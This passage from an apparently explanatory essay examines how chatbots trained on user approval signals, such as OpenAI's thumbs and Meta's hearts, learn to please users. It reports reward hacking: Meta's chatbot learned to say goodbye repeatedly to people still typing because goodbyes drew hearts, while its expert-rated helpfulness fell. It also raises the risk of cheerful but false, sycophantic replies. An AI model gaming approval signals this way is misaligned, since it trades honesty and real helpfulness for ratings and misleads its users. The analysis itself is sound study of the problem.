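OpenAI continued to use its customers' judgements. In December 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that Altman had told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". This approach had greatly increased the number of people using ChatGPT each day, and Altman thought the company had dealt with its worst effects.

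GPT-4o had also learned from side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day, according to people involved in training who were quoted in the same Wall Street Journal story. Early versions trained heavily on these comparisons were popular but hardly better at science or reasoning, and some staff warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. So when OpenAI added the thumbs signal in April, it had already trained the model to suit its users' tastes.

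*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the effects of such training more precisely. The researchers, at Meta, trained a reward model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies would get a heart from the user, as about 0.1% of replies did. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

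| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. But the chatbot's score from a reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences fell by 16%, so Han and colleagues' statement that the chatbot maintained its helpfulness is too favorable.

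The chatbot said goodbye more often because users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to people who were still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and wrote in a more cheerful tone, but they didn't write longer replies. Han and colleagues didn't measure agreement with false claims, so the experiment doesn't show that hearts made the chatbot sycophantic. But they found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, so it would have done little to discourage replies that were cheerful but false.

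### Experienced answerers and trained models

On Google Answers, tips rose with experience more clearly than answer quality did, so answerers may have learned that askers liked longer answers and more links, much as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because users liked it. The evidence from Meta is stronger because Han and colleagues varied the reward and assigned users at random, which Edelman could not do.

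Answerers and models differ in how far the learning could go. An answerer wrote for many people, and padding that pleased one asker might annoy the next. The same reward model usually scores a model throughout training, so a phrase that gets an undeserved high score will keep getting it until the developer intervenes. The model also gets far more practice. The answerers in Raban's study wrote about 100 answers each on average, while the training Han and colleagues describe implies around five million scored responses.

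Answerers could also choose to be honest even if it meant a bad rating, as West did about the misattributed quotation. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, how often a trained model corrects a user depends only on how often the original model did so, the rewards and β, so training protects honesty only if the rewards favour it.

A flattering answerer misled one asker at a time, while ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the April update. But OpenAI could replace the model for all of them in about a day. Google had no comparable way to undo what hundreds of answerers had learned about pleasing their customers.
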